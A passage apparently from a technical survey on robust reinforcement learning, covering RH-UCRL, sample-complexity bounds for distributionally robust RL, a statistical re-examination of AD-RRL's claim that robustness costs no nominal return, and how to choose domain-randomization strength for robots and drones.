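Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, built the curious half of such an agent, without the robustness. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, learns a model that outputs a prediction μ and a standard deviation u for its epistemic uncertainty. In each episode t it picks the policy

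π_t = argmax over π of ( max over z of J(π, μ + βzu) ), with −1 ≤ z ≤ 1

The number β sets the width of the error bars, and z is a function that picks a point inside them for every state and action. If the model predicts an angular velocity of 1.0 with u = 0.2, then at β = 1 the agent may plan as though the velocity will be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause call z a *hallucinated* control because the agent plans as if it could steer the outcome. An ordinary policy-learning algorithm can train z as an extra set of actions, which makes the problem practical to solve.

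Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added an adversary to make RH-UCRL. The adversary follows its own policy ψ, and its actions b affect the next state along with the agent's. The model therefore predicts μ(s, a, b) with uncertainty u(s, a, b), and the algorithm computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the return for any pair of policies:

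J_o(π, ψ) = max over z of J(π, ψ, μ + βzu)

J_p(π, ψ) = min over z of J(π, ψ, μ + βzu)

Each episode then has three stages:

1. The agent picks the best worst-case policy under the optimistic estimate, π_t = argmax over π of ( min over ψ of J_o(π, ψ) ).
2. The adversary picks the most damaging reply under the pessimistic estimate, ψ_t = argmin over ψ of J_p(π_t, ψ).
3. Both policies act in the real system for one episode, and the algorithm refits the model to what happened.

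After the last episode, RH-UCRL returns the policy π_t with the highest J_p(π_t, ψ_t) of all those it tried. This requires no extra computation because stage 2 already computes these values. If the adversary has only one possible policy, RH-UCRL reduces to H-UCRL, so H-UCRL is its non-robust counterpart.

To see why the combination works, write W(π) for the true worst-case return of π and π* for the best robust policy. If the true dynamics lie inside the error bars, J_o is never below the true return and J_p is never above it. Since π_t has the best optimistic worst case, W(π*) ≤ J_o(π_t, ψ_t). Since ψ_t is the most damaging reply, W(π_t) ≥ J_p(π_t, ψ_t). Therefore

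W(π*) − W(π_t) ≤ J_o(π_t, ψ_t) − J_p(π_t, ψ_t)

The right-hand side is large only if the episode visits states where the model is uncertain, and the algorithm learns from those visits. If the right-hand side is small, π_t is already close to the best robust policy.

The argument assumes that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every component of the true next state lies within βu of the prediction, for all states, actions and episodes at once. Curi and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks, rescaled its uncertainty on held-out data after each episode, and set β = 1. If errors were normally distributed with standard deviation u, only 68 percent of single predictions would fall within u of the true value. If the errors were also independent, all eleven components of Hopper's state would do so together only 1.5 percent of the time. The experiments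 therefore test the idea under conditions that the theorem does not cover.

The theorem's bound on the number of episodes is also very loose. It grows in proportion to C^(2H), where H is the episode length and C, which is at least 1, rises with the sensitivity of the dynamics and policies to small changes in the state. With C = 1.1 and a Hopper episode of 1,000 steps, this factor is about 10⁸³. The theorem proves that RH-UCRL eventually finds a near-optimal robust policy when the dynamics are smooth enough, but it can't be used to predict how long that takes.

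### What RH-UCRL learned in practice

In the first test, a pendulum starts at rest, hanging down, and has to swing up and balance. The adversary could change the pendulum's mass and gravity by up to a fraction α, take over the motor with probability α, or change only the mass, once per episode. RH-UCRL and H-UCRL trained for 200 episodes, H-UCRL under nominal physics only. The other robust methods were RARL, the action-robust algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, and EPOpt, which draws random physical parameters and trains on the worst fraction of returns.

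The robust baselines never learned to swing the pendulum up, although RARL had 1,000 episodes. H-UCRL learned the maneuver, but its return fell sharply as the perturbations grew. RH-UCRL also learned it, and its return fell less.

The three rivals failed because they explored poorly, but their failure doesn't show that pessimism was the cause. All three are model-free, so they also lack RH-UCRL's learned model, and non-robust agents can fail in the same way. In the 2020 pendulum experiments, rewards were sparse, and every method solved the task when torque carried no penalty. With a penalty, the agents that maximized expected return under their model left the pendulum hanging, while H-UCRL still swung it up.

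Experiments on six MuJoCo robots give cleaner evidence because Curi and colleagues also tested versions of RH-UCRL with parts removed. One version kept the model and the adversary but dropped optimism and pessimism about the model. Another kept the optimistic agent but had the adversary choose its best response to the expected dynamics. After training, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case return, and on the pole-balancing task it was the only method to find a robust policy. When the adversary instead shared the agent's controls, the reduced versions did better, perhaps because the adversary's interference provided enough exploration.

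In the mass-change tests, the adversary set the robot's mass once per episode, between 0.001 and 2 times its nominal value (0.5 to 1.5 times for Swimmer, because extreme values caused numerical errors). RH-UCRL trained for 200 episodes, and domain randomization and EPOpt for 1,000. Over five runs per method, RH-UCRL's return stayed nearly constant across the range of masses on every robot except Walker. H-UCRL's return fell when the mass changed, most of all on HalfCheetah. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

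Two of the reduced versions show how an adversary can waste a small training budget. On the pole-balancing task, the best-response adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never changed it, so the agent did badly at every other mass. On Hopper, the version without optimism did worse than a model-free version of the same algorithm. Curi and colleagues suggest that the episodes ended too early to supply enough data for the model. Early endings are also a reason to count steps rather than episodes, since 200 episodes of Hopper can contain 200,000 steps, or 4,000 if the robot falls after 20 steps each time.

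Robust policies often had better returns without an adversary than policies from non-robust algorithms, which Curi and colleagues attribute to better exploration. An adversary that explores can therefore speed up learning. It also requires more computation, because RH-UCRL trains five policy networks (the agent, two adversaries and two hallucinated controls) and H-UCRL trains two.

The main practical limit of RH-UCRL is that its adversary must act on the real system during training. Curi and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to brake, where training would include braking on deliberately changed surfaces. For a mass test, someone would have to reload the robot between episodes. RH-UCRL needs no simulator, but like domain randomization and M2TD3, it needs a system whose physics someone can change. Its 200 episodes are therefore not comparable with RMBPO's budget, which consists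 entirely of data from nominal physics.

### How many samples a robust policy needs

Theory can separate the difficulty of the robust objective from the quality of any one algorithm. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines *sample complexity* as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen limit. For a robust policy, the error ε is how far its worst-case return falls below that of the best robust policy.

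Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems with S states and A actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a rectangular uncertainty set of radius σ. The learner can sample a next state from any state and action, which a real robot does not allow. They measured the radius with either total variation distance, under which the adversary can move a fraction σ of the probability, or χ² distance, which is the sum of (P − P₀)²/P₀ over all next states. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

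| Problem | Samples needed | Compared with ordinary, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Total variation, σ up to about 1 − γ | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Total variation, larger σ | SA / ((1 − γ)²σε²) | one tenth at σ = 0.1 |
| χ², σ about 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 |

A total-variation adversary reduces the number of samples needed to learn because it shortens the agent's effective horizon. Suppose the worst state is a fall with value 0. At every step, the adversary moves a fraction σ of the probability to the fall, so everything after that step counts for only 1 − σ as much. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the agent looks about 9 steps ahead instead of 100.

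The robust learner's saving in samples depends on measuring error in points. In this example, robust values cannot exceed about 9, while ordinary values can reach 100, so an error of one point is 11 percent of the maximum robust value but only 1 percent of the maximum ordinary value. If both learners must come within 1 percent of their own maximum, the robust learner needs roughly 12 times as many samples as the ordinary one. Neither sample count predicts how soon the robust agent reaches a given nominal return, which the learning curves measure.

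The χ² distance makes learning harder because the adversary can greatly increase the probability of rare events. Suppose a hop ends in a fall with probability 0.0001. At σ = 1, a χ² adversary can raise this to about 0.0101. If the true probability is 0.0002, the adversary can raise it to 0.0143. An error of 0.0001 in the learner's estimate therefore becomes an error of 0.0042 in the worst case, 42 times as large, and removing it would take many more samples. Under total variation, the same error stays at 0.0001. Shi and colleagues prove that, for very large σ, the number of samples a χ² set requires keeps growing in proportion to σ.

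RMBPO uses a KL set, which also lets the adversary inflate rare events. According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), a sufficient number of samples is of the order of

(SA/ε²) × ( 1/(p(1 − γ)³) + e^σ/(1 − γ)⁴ )

where p is the smallest positive transition probability. With p = 0.001, the first term alone is 1,000 times the ordinary requirement. The formula says nothing direct about Hopper, whose states are continuous and have no smallest probability.

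The number of samples needed also depends on how rewards are combined into a return. When the objective is average reward per step, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* proves that every algorithm needs at least on the order of SA(min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²)/ε² samples when ε is small. H₀ and H_σ measure how much the starting state matters in the ordinary and robust problems, respectively. If both are 100 and σ = 0.1, the bracket is 1,100, compared with 100 for an ordinary problem, so robustness requires more samples here.

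### Learning from the nominal environment alone

An agent without a simulator sees only the states that it reaches. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning a robust policy this way can be impossible. Suppose the floor is never slippery in training, and a sliding Hopper must bend its knee in one version of the problem and straighten it in another. Nominal training is identical in both versions, so the agent cannot learn which to do, however many episodes it runs. The paper measures performance by *robust regret*, the sum over episodes of the gap in worst-case return between the best robust policy and the policy in use. In its hard examples, regret grows at least in proportion to σHK, where K is the number of episodes and H is their length, so the average gap per episode does not shrink to zero.

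Their remedy is to assume that the worst state has a robust value of zero. The adversary then does the most harm by sending the agent to that state. Because the state's value is already known, the agent doesn't need to explore states it cannot reach. Hopper nearly satisfies this assumption because a fallen robot has a value of 0, but Reacher does not because its rewards are negative. Under the assumption, learning with a total-variation uncertainty set takes about min(H, 1/σ) × H²SA/ε² samples. This matches the ordinary non-robust rate at σ = 0 and falls as σ grows, as it does with a simulator.

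A weaker assumption limits how much more often the agent visits any state under the worst-case physics than under the nominal physics. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) gives a regret bound whose main term grows with the square root of the product of this ratio and the number of episodes, K. If sliding is 100 times as common under the worst-case physics, then by this bound the agent needs roughly 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret per episode.

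*ORVIT* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) drops both assumptions for χ² and KL sets. Its algorithm learns a transition model from the nominal environment and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. For χ² sets it needs about H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² samples, which is provably optimal up to logarithmic factors. For KL sets, the upper bound contains the factor exp(2H²), about 10¹³⁹⁰ for the 40-step episodes in some of the paper's tests, but the lower bound does not. Neither set lets the adversary reach a state that has zero probability under nominal physics, so the impossibility result does not apply, and the guarantees do not cover stronger gravity.

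In tests on a gambling problem and a small grid world, ORVIT reached a given robust accuracy in fewer episodes than UCB-VI, a non-robust algorithm. This is weak evidence about learning speed, because UCB-VI is designed to find the nominal optimum and may never reach the robust one. Plotting nominal return against episodes for both algorithms would show whether robustness slowed learning.

### The CartPole tests

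Those tests used small tables of states. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks with an algorithm called RFL. Under total variation, RFL's sample bound is H²·min(H, 1/σ)² times the standard bound for a non-robust learner, if the two problems are otherwise equally complex. For 500-step episodes (H = 500) and σ = 0.5, the factor is one million. Both are upper bounds, so the ratio does not prove that robust learning is slower.

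Every agent trained on CartPole for 500 episodes under nominal physics, with three seeds. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps and earns a point per step. The non-robust baselines were DQN, a standard value-based algorithm, and two versions of GOLF, one of which also uses RFL's extra network and has σ = 0.

| Change at test time | RFL | Non-robust baselines |
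|---|---|---|
| Pole 0.25 to 2 times nominal length | near 500 | 330 to 480 for the best baseline |
| Push 40 to 80 percent weaker | 150 to 400 | below 260 for DQN, mostly 60 to 380 for GOLF |

The first row includes the nominal pole, so even the best baseline seems to have scored below 500 in its own training environment. On a task this easy, that suggests the baselines had not finished training, and the robust agent may have just learned faster. The comparison also favors RFL because Ghosh and colleagues chose one of its settings separately for each kind of perturbation.

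There is a simpler explanation for the faster learning. CartPole's simulator is deterministic, and a fallen pole is worth 0, so an exact total-variation backup becomes

V(s) ← max over a of ( r + γ(1 − σ)V(s′) )

This is an ordinary backup with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the factor is 0.495, so the agent looks about two steps ahead. RFL's networks only approximate this backup, but GOLF trained with a discount factor of 0.495 would be a natural baseline. If it learned as fast as RFL and performed as well on short and long poles, the gain would come from the shorter horizon and would not require an adversary.

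## Worked example: checking a claim that robustness costs nothing

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere write that their training "does not trade nominal optimality for robustness", meaning that AD-RRL does not lose return in its own training environment. Some loss would be unsurprising, because AD-RRL steers a diffusion model toward low-return trajectories and trains its policy on them. The paper includes enough numbers to check the claim.

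### What they ran

The AD-RRL paper compares seven agents, each trained for 1.5 million steps on each of five MuJoCo tasks. The agents are AD-RRL, PolyGRAD, PPO, TRPO, CVaR-PPO, M2TD3 and DR-PPO, which is PPO with domain randomization. The plots show means over five training runs, with bands of one standard error. After training, the paper tests the agents with one physical parameter changed at a time. The ranges below are approximate because the paper gives them only on the axes of the plots.

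| Task | Test range, as a multiple of the nominal value |
|---|---|
| Hopper | mass 0.6–1.3, friction 0.5–2.0, gravity 0.85–1.10 |
| HalfCheetah | mass 0.6–2.0, friction 0.6–2.0, gravity 0.9–1.3 |
| Walker | mass 0.6–1.3, friction 1.0–2.5 |
| Reacher | gear ratio 0.6–1.8 |
| InvertedPendulum | pole mass 0.5–2.5, cart mass 0.6–1.8, gravity 0.6–1.4 |

DR-PPO and M2TD3 cannot have trained under fixed physics, although the description of the experiments says that all agents did. DR-PPO drew new masses and friction values during training, and M2TD3 is designed to train against a range of parameters. The "training environment" in the published table is therefore only one of many in which these two agents trained.

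Neither the experiments section nor the hyperparameter tables give the value of α, and the submission came without code. AD-RRL turns into PolyGRAD as α approaches 1, so with a mild adversary (α near 1) it would lose little performance in the training environment simply because the two algorithms would be nearly the same.

The appendix gives a second reason to doubt the adversary's strength. AD-RRL caps each guidance step to keep the trajectory inside a bounded region, whose size Foffano, Russo and Proutiere set to three times the noise level of the current denoising step. That noise level is small late in denoising, so if the states are scaled to a spread of about 1, as is usual, at least one value in the trajectory will already lie outside the region. The formula for the cap then gives a negative step, which would push the trajectory toward higher returns. The pseudocode omits this cap,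 and the code may too, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check.

### The gap to PolyGRAD

PolyGRAD is AD-RRL's non-robust counterpart, so the nominal cost is PolyGRAD's return minus AD-RRL's. The standard error of this difference is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the two agents' standard errors. For Hopper that is √(13.8² + 52.4²) = 54, and AD-RRL is 67 points behind, or 1.2 standard errors. The last column gives the upper end of a 95 percent interval for the nominal cost, calculated with Welch's method, which allows for unequal spreads and only five runs per agent. The differences use unrounded returns.

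| Task | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD | AD-RRL minus PolyGRAD | In standard errors | Largest plausible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 ± 14 | 3,347 ± 52 | −67 | −1.2 | 210 (6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,126 ± 247 | 3,879 ± 626 | +247 | +0.4 | 1,460 (38%) |
| Walker | 4,358 ± 187 | 3,489 ± 457 | +868 | +1.8 | 380 (11%) |
| Reacher | −3.97 ± 0.13 | −4.48 ± 0.13 | +0.51 | +2.8 | below zero |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 0 | – | – |

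The table shows no sign that AD-RRL's robustness lowers its return in the training environment. On Hopper, where the runs agree closely, the table also rules out a loss of much more than 6 percent. On HalfCheetah, the runs vary so much that AD-RRL's return could be a third lower than PolyGRAD's and still be consistent with the table. On InvertedPendulum, four of the seven agents reached the maximum return of 1,000, so the task can't separate those four, but it is still one of the four tasks on which AD-RRL is credited with the best mean return.

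Only the Reacher gap is larger than chance would normally produce. If the two agents were equally good, a gap of 2.8 standard errors would occur about 2.4 percent of the time on a single task, but the chance of at least one such gap across four tasks is about 9 percent. Since a true nominal cost cannot be negative, a real gap would mean that PolyGRAD had not learned Reacher as well as it could. That is plausible because Rigter and colleagues, who developed PolyGRAD, published its returns on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d but not on Reacher, so its settings may not suit that task.

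Foffano, Russo and Proutiere dismiss the Hopper gap because they say it falls within overlapping confidence intervals. The intervals they print extend one standard error on each side and do not overlap (one ends at 3,294.1 and the other starts at 3,294.6), although 95 percent intervals do. In either case, the gap could easily be chance, but it could also be real.

"Optimality" is too strong a word for any of these returns. On HalfCheetah, a TD3 agent that Tanabe and colleagues trained with domain randomization had a return of at least 6,760 on every floor in a range that includes the nominal one. AD-RRL's 4,126 is far below that, although the training lengths differ and the simulator versions may too. Rigter and colleagues also found that PolyGRAD learned more slowly than DreamerV3 and reached a lower final return, and they note that off-policy model-free algorithms do better than on-policy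 ones on these robots. The comparison therefore shows that two agents have similar returns when both are far below the best known HalfCheetah return. The robust objective might reduce the return only for an agent that runs faster than either.

### The other baselines

The remaining five agents don't enter the nominal cost, but they carry the broader claim that AD-RRL beats existing robust methods.

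| Agent | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.17 ± 0.57 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.80 ± 1.44 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| TRPO | 3,270 ± 273 | 2,015 ± 540 | 3,091 ± 268 | −6.22 ± 0.85 | 961 ± 39 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,164 ± 511 | −6.06 ± 0.32 | 980 ± 20 |
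| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.28 ± 5.75 | 635 ± 192 |

M2TD3 scored 362 on Hopper, about a third of what a robot would collect by standing still, so the agent fell over instead of learning a cautious gait. Too little training is probably not the main cause, because M2TD3 was still stuck on Hopper after 3 million steps in a later test. Tanabe and colleagues had given it 2 million steps when one parameter varied and 5 million when three did.

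The parameter range is a more plausible explanation. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere took M2TD3 from its public code and wrote a new configuration only for Reacher, so the other tasks presumably ran with existing ones. Hopper's two- and three-parameter configurations include only torsos lighter than the nominal one, so an M2TD3 agent that used either would never have trained on the robot in this table. The original M2TD3 agents averaged 850 points on the three-parameter set, with a worst-case return of 284, and the 362 here lies between those figures. The match is closer on InvertedPendulum, where the score here is 635 and the original average on the two-parameter set was 613. This evidence is circumstantial, and knowing which configurations were used would settle the question.

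DR-PPO has a lower mean than plain PPO on two tasks, Hopper and Reacher. The Hopper gap is 683 points with a standard error of 648, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The Reacher gap is about seven standard errors, and the range of gear ratios used in training almost certainly explains it. DR-PPO and M2TD3 both trained on gear ratios from 50 to 500, while the standard arm has a gear ratio of 200. The same command produces ten times as much torque at the top of that range as at the bottom, and DR-PPO doesn't observe the gear ratio. The two agents trained on the wide range scored −16 and −21, while the five trained only on the standard gear ratio scored between −4 and −6.3.

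The sweep tested gears only from about 120 to 360. Hopper has the same mismatch. DR-PPO trained on masses from 0.5 to 6.5 kilograms. If these are torso masses, the sweep covered only about 2.1 to 4.6 kilograms, so roughly 60 percent of the training episodes used masses outside the tested range. DR-PPO thus gave up nominal return for robustness to values that the sweep never tested. The gravity tests have the opposite mismatch, because they vary a parameter that is not on DR-PPO's list of randomized parameters.

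Foffano, Russo and Proutiere remark that PPO and TRPO were surprisingly stable when the physics changed, and credit the well-tuned implementations in the Stable-Baselines3 library. Good tuning may be part of it, but it would more directly explain a high nominal return, which these agents did not have on the walking robots, apart from TRPO on Hopper. PPO collected 1,894 points on Walker, less than half of AD-RRL's return. A slow gait has less return to lose when the floor or the torso changes, so a flat curve at such a low return is weak evidence of robustness. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could save a PolyGRAD checkpoint when its nominal return equals PPO's and run both agents through the sweep. If the PolyGRAD checkpoint is just as stable, the slow gait was responsible and the library had little to do with it.

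The TRPO result on Hopper is harder to explain away. TRPO uses neither an adversary nor a learned model, yet its nominal return is almost the same as AD-RRL's (3,270 against 3,280).

### Under changed physics

The sweep results appear only as curves, without worst-case or average returns.

On Hopper, PolyGRAD starts slightly ahead at the nominal values, but AD-RRL overtakes it as the mass or gravity changes. A better nominal policy cannot explain that lead, so this is the best evidence that the guidance adds robustness. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere describe PolyGRAD as sacrificing robustness for its slightly better nominal return. This implies that AD-RRL gives up some nominal return for robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it makes no trade-off. AD-RRL's return also falls under extreme changes to Hopper, though it stays above the other agents'.

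If the experimenters changed only the floor's friction, varying it from 0.5 to 2.0 in Hopper had no effect, because the foot's coefficient of 2.0 overrides any lower value.

AD-RRL's lead over PolyGRAD is hardest to interpret on HalfCheetah and Walker. Its nominal return is 247 points higher on HalfCheetah and 868 higher on Walker, so it would stay ahead even if both agents lost return at the same rate. Comparing each agent's drop from its own nominal return would show how much of the lead comes from robustness.

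The agents differed less on Reacher, where AD-RRL did as well as the others or better. On InvertedPendulum, AD-RRL matched or beat the other agents as gravity changed, but its return, like most agents', dropped when the cart became much heavier.

### Learning speed and computing time

The learning curves cover all seven agents in the nominal environment. AD-RRL reached its final return at least as quickly as the others, most clearly on HalfCheetah and Walker, and Foffano, Russo and Proutiere conclude that it sacrifices no learning speed. That conclusion is reasonable for the comparison with PolyGRAD, within the noise of five runs, but it does not extend to faster model-based agents such as MBPO, which was not among the baselines. MBPO's usual budget for Hopper is 125,000 steps, a twelfth of AD-RRL's.

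In a further test, the model-free agents trained for 3 million steps while AD-RRL kept its 1.5 million. AD-RRL still matched or beat them on every task in the nominal environment. It also did so under changed physics, except on Walker, where M2TD3 had caught up with it in the nominal environment and outperformed it when the physics changed. M2TD3 had not finished learning to walk at 1.5 million steps, so the main comparison understates its performance on Walker.

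DR-PPO (on Hopper and Walker) and TRPO (on Hopper) did worse under changed physics after the longer training. The explanation given is overfitting to the nominal environment. That may be right for TRPO, but it fits DR-PPO badly because DR-PPO doesn't train on a single nominal environment. Noise between runs is a simpler explanation, since DR-PPO's Hopper returns at 1.5 million steps had a standard deviation of about 1,080 points.

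Robustness did increase computing time. One AD-RRL run took 3 days and 20 hours on a machine with an A100 graphics processor, and one PolyGRAD run took 2 days and 14 hours, so the guidance and its second network added 48 percent. The PPO variants and TRPO finished in half an hour on a laptop, and M2TD3 in two to three and a half hours. On a physical Hopper, 1.5 million steps would take 3.3 hours of robot time. Including computing, AD-RRL would take about 95 hours in total, while PPO would take less than 8 even with twice as many steps.

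### Runs that would settle the claim

1. **Several values of α in the same code.** Train AD-RRL at α = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, with the same seeds and settings, and plot nominal and worst-case return for each. The run at α = 1 replaces PolyGRAD as the counterpart and rules out differences between the two codebases. If the nominal return stays level while the worst-case return rises, the claim is right for that range of α. If neither changes, the adversary was too weak to test it.
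2. **Longer training for AD-RRL and PolyGRAD.** The 3-million-step test extended only the model-free agents. Running both diffusion agents that long would show whether the Hopper gap closes and whether PolyGRAD catches up on Walker and Reacher.
3. **More runs, with a tolerated loss fixed in advance.** To show that the cost is below 10 percent of PolyGRAD's return when it is really zero, an experimenter would need about 40 runs per agent on Walker and 60 on HalfCheetah at the present spread. The HalfCheetah runs alone would occupy one A100 for about a year. It would be cheaper to find out first why PolyGRAD's returns vary so much.
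4. **A strong nominal reference.** Train SAC or TD3 in the unchanged simulator for several million steps. If its HalfCheetah return is far above 4,126, the claim should refer to "PolyGRAD's return" instead of "optimality".

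## Setting the strength of robustness, or adapting instead

Every robust method has a strength setting, like α in AD-RRL, and whoever uses the method has to choose its value.

| Method | Strength setting | Stronger when the setting is | New training run for each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMBPO | η, the weight on lowering the agent's value | larger | Yes |
| AD-RRL | α, the fraction of worst trajectories | smaller | Yes |
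| Post-hoc planner | Radius of the adversary's pushes | larger | No |
| Domain randomization | Width of the parameter ranges | wider | Yes |
| M2TD3 | Width of the ranges the adversary picks from | wider | Yes |

The settings have different units, and none converts directly into points of return. The practical way to choose a value is to measure the returns it produces.

### Choosing a strength by experiment

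1. Before training, fix the range of physics the agent may meet and the lowest return that is acceptable anywhere in that range. This return is the *floor*.
2. Train the agent at about five strengths, including zero, with several seeds each. For the post-hoc planner, train once and plan at each strength.
3. Run every policy in the nominal environment and over a tuning set of changed physics. Plot one point per strength, with nominal return on one axis and worst-case return on the other.
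4. Discard every *dominated* setting, meaning one for which another setting has a higher return on both axes.
5. Of the settings that remain, take the weakest one that meets the floor.
6. Train new seeds at that setting and report their returns on perturbations that played no part in the choice.

In an invented example that extends the two gaits, the experiment gives these returns:

| Strength | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
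|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 900 |
| 1 | 2,950 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,600 | 2,200 |
| 8 | 1,900 | 1,700 |

Strength 4 is better than strength 8 on both axes. Strengths 2 and 4 both meet a floor of 1,800, but strength 2 has a nominal return 200 points higher.

Noise across runs can change which strength to choose. With ten runs per setting and a standard deviation of 400, each worst-case return has an interval of ±290. The lower end of the interval is 1,710 for strength 2, which is below the floor, and 1,910 for strength 4. Someone who must meet the floor should either choose strength 4 or train about 20 runs at strength 2, which would narrow its interval to about ±190.

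No setting meets a floor of 2,500, and a stronger adversary would not help because the worst-case return peaks at strength 4. The designer would have to narrow the range of physics by measuring the robot, train a better agent, or let the agent adapt after a change. If there is no natural floor, a designer who knows roughly how often the physics changes can use the break-even probability to choose between two settings. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, gives a rougher rule that worst-case caution helps when the target conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, and otherwise lowers performance needlessly.

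### When more randomization helps even the nominal score

Under the procedure, nominal return is expected to fall as strength rises. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, measured something different on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 centimeters tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. They trained walking policies with three widths of domain randomization and measured how much the robot's forward speed differed from the commanded speed.

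| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and link masses (times nominal) | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay before a command acts | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
| Forward-speed error (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The middle width did best, and the narrow ranges did worse than the wide ones. This is probably because the policies were trained in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested in another, MuJoCo. The two compute contact between foot and floor differently, so the dynamics were misspecified even for a MuJoCo robot with nominal parameters. Policies trained on narrow ranges were not robust enough to handle that difference. Wider ranges made the policies more robust but also more cautious, and beyond some width the caution reduced performance more than the robustness improved it. An additional test in Isaac Gym at nominal parameters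 would separately measure how much performance is lost to robustness in the training environment, and the narrow policy might well have done best there.

The three errors are reported without intervals and seem inconsistent with another result in the same paper. In a test of joint dynamics, policies trained with randomization averaged 0.42 meters per second under nominal conditions when the command was 0.8. A mean shortfall of 0.38 implies a root-mean-square error of at least 0.38, almost twice the 0.201 in the table. The U-shape is plausible, but the location of its lowest point is uncertain. The study also widened all the ranges together, so it cannot show which parameter mattered. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed with the width of the ranges.

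### What randomization cost a racing drone

Drone racing shows the trade-off more clearly, because the task is to fly fast. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies to fly a small quadcopter with 3-inch propellers through seven gates on a figure-eight track. They first estimated the drone's parameters from manual flights, then multiplied each parameter by a random factor within 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent of 1 for training. They tested each policy in 1,000 simulated episodes at the estimated parameters and in three real flights of up to 12 seconds.

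| Randomization | Simulated return | Simulated crashes | Real return (mean of three flights) | Gates passed per real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 | 0.6% | 8.1 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 0.3% | 59.7 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 0% | 55.6 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 0% | 53.6 | 37 |

In simulation, randomization reduced the 3-inch drone's return by 1 percent at a width of 10 percent, 12 percent at 20 and 24 percent at 30. For a larger drone with 5-inch propellers, the reductions at the same widths were 7, 11 and 25 percent. The policy trained without randomization had the best simulated return but failed after a few gates on the real 3-inch drone. If simulation is the nominal environment and the real drone is the changed one, the widths of 20 and 30 percent are dominated, and any floor above 8.1 leads to choosing 10 percent.

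That choice is specific to this drone. The real flights cover only one set of physics, which varied slightly as the battery ran down over the three flights, and each row describes a single trained policy. The 20 percent policy could do better with a damaged propeller.

Ferede and colleagues also trained one policy on ranges that covered both drones, and it was the only policy that could fly both. Even the 3-inch policy with 30 percent randomization crashed in 99.8 percent of simulated flights on the 5-inch drone. The combined policy's simulated return was lower than that of the unrandomized policy, by 18 percent on the 3-inch drone and 23 percent on the 5-inch drone.

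How much randomization a robot needs also depends on the task. A racing drone at the limit of its thrust has less room to correct an error than one flying to a target position. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) tested another small quadcopter on flying to target positions. Without randomization, it still flew level and stable, and lost accuracy mainly in height. Very wide randomization degraded its control considerably, and the paper recommends ranges of ±10 to ±20 percent.

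The choice of which parameters to randomize matters as much as how widely to vary them. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained policies for a one-eighth-scale racing car and multiplied its parameters by random factors with standard deviations of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. As they randomized friction more, lap times rose and the car strayed less from the track. Randomizing every parameter, including mass and weight distribution, gave slower laps and more time off the track than randomizing friction alone. They chose to randomize only friction, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

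Lee (2026), in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends that designers first measure the dynamics that matter and then randomize only what remains uncertain. This applies to learned models too. An RMBPO agent whose nominal environment already matches the robot's true mass needs a weaker adversary.

### Slowing the adversary down

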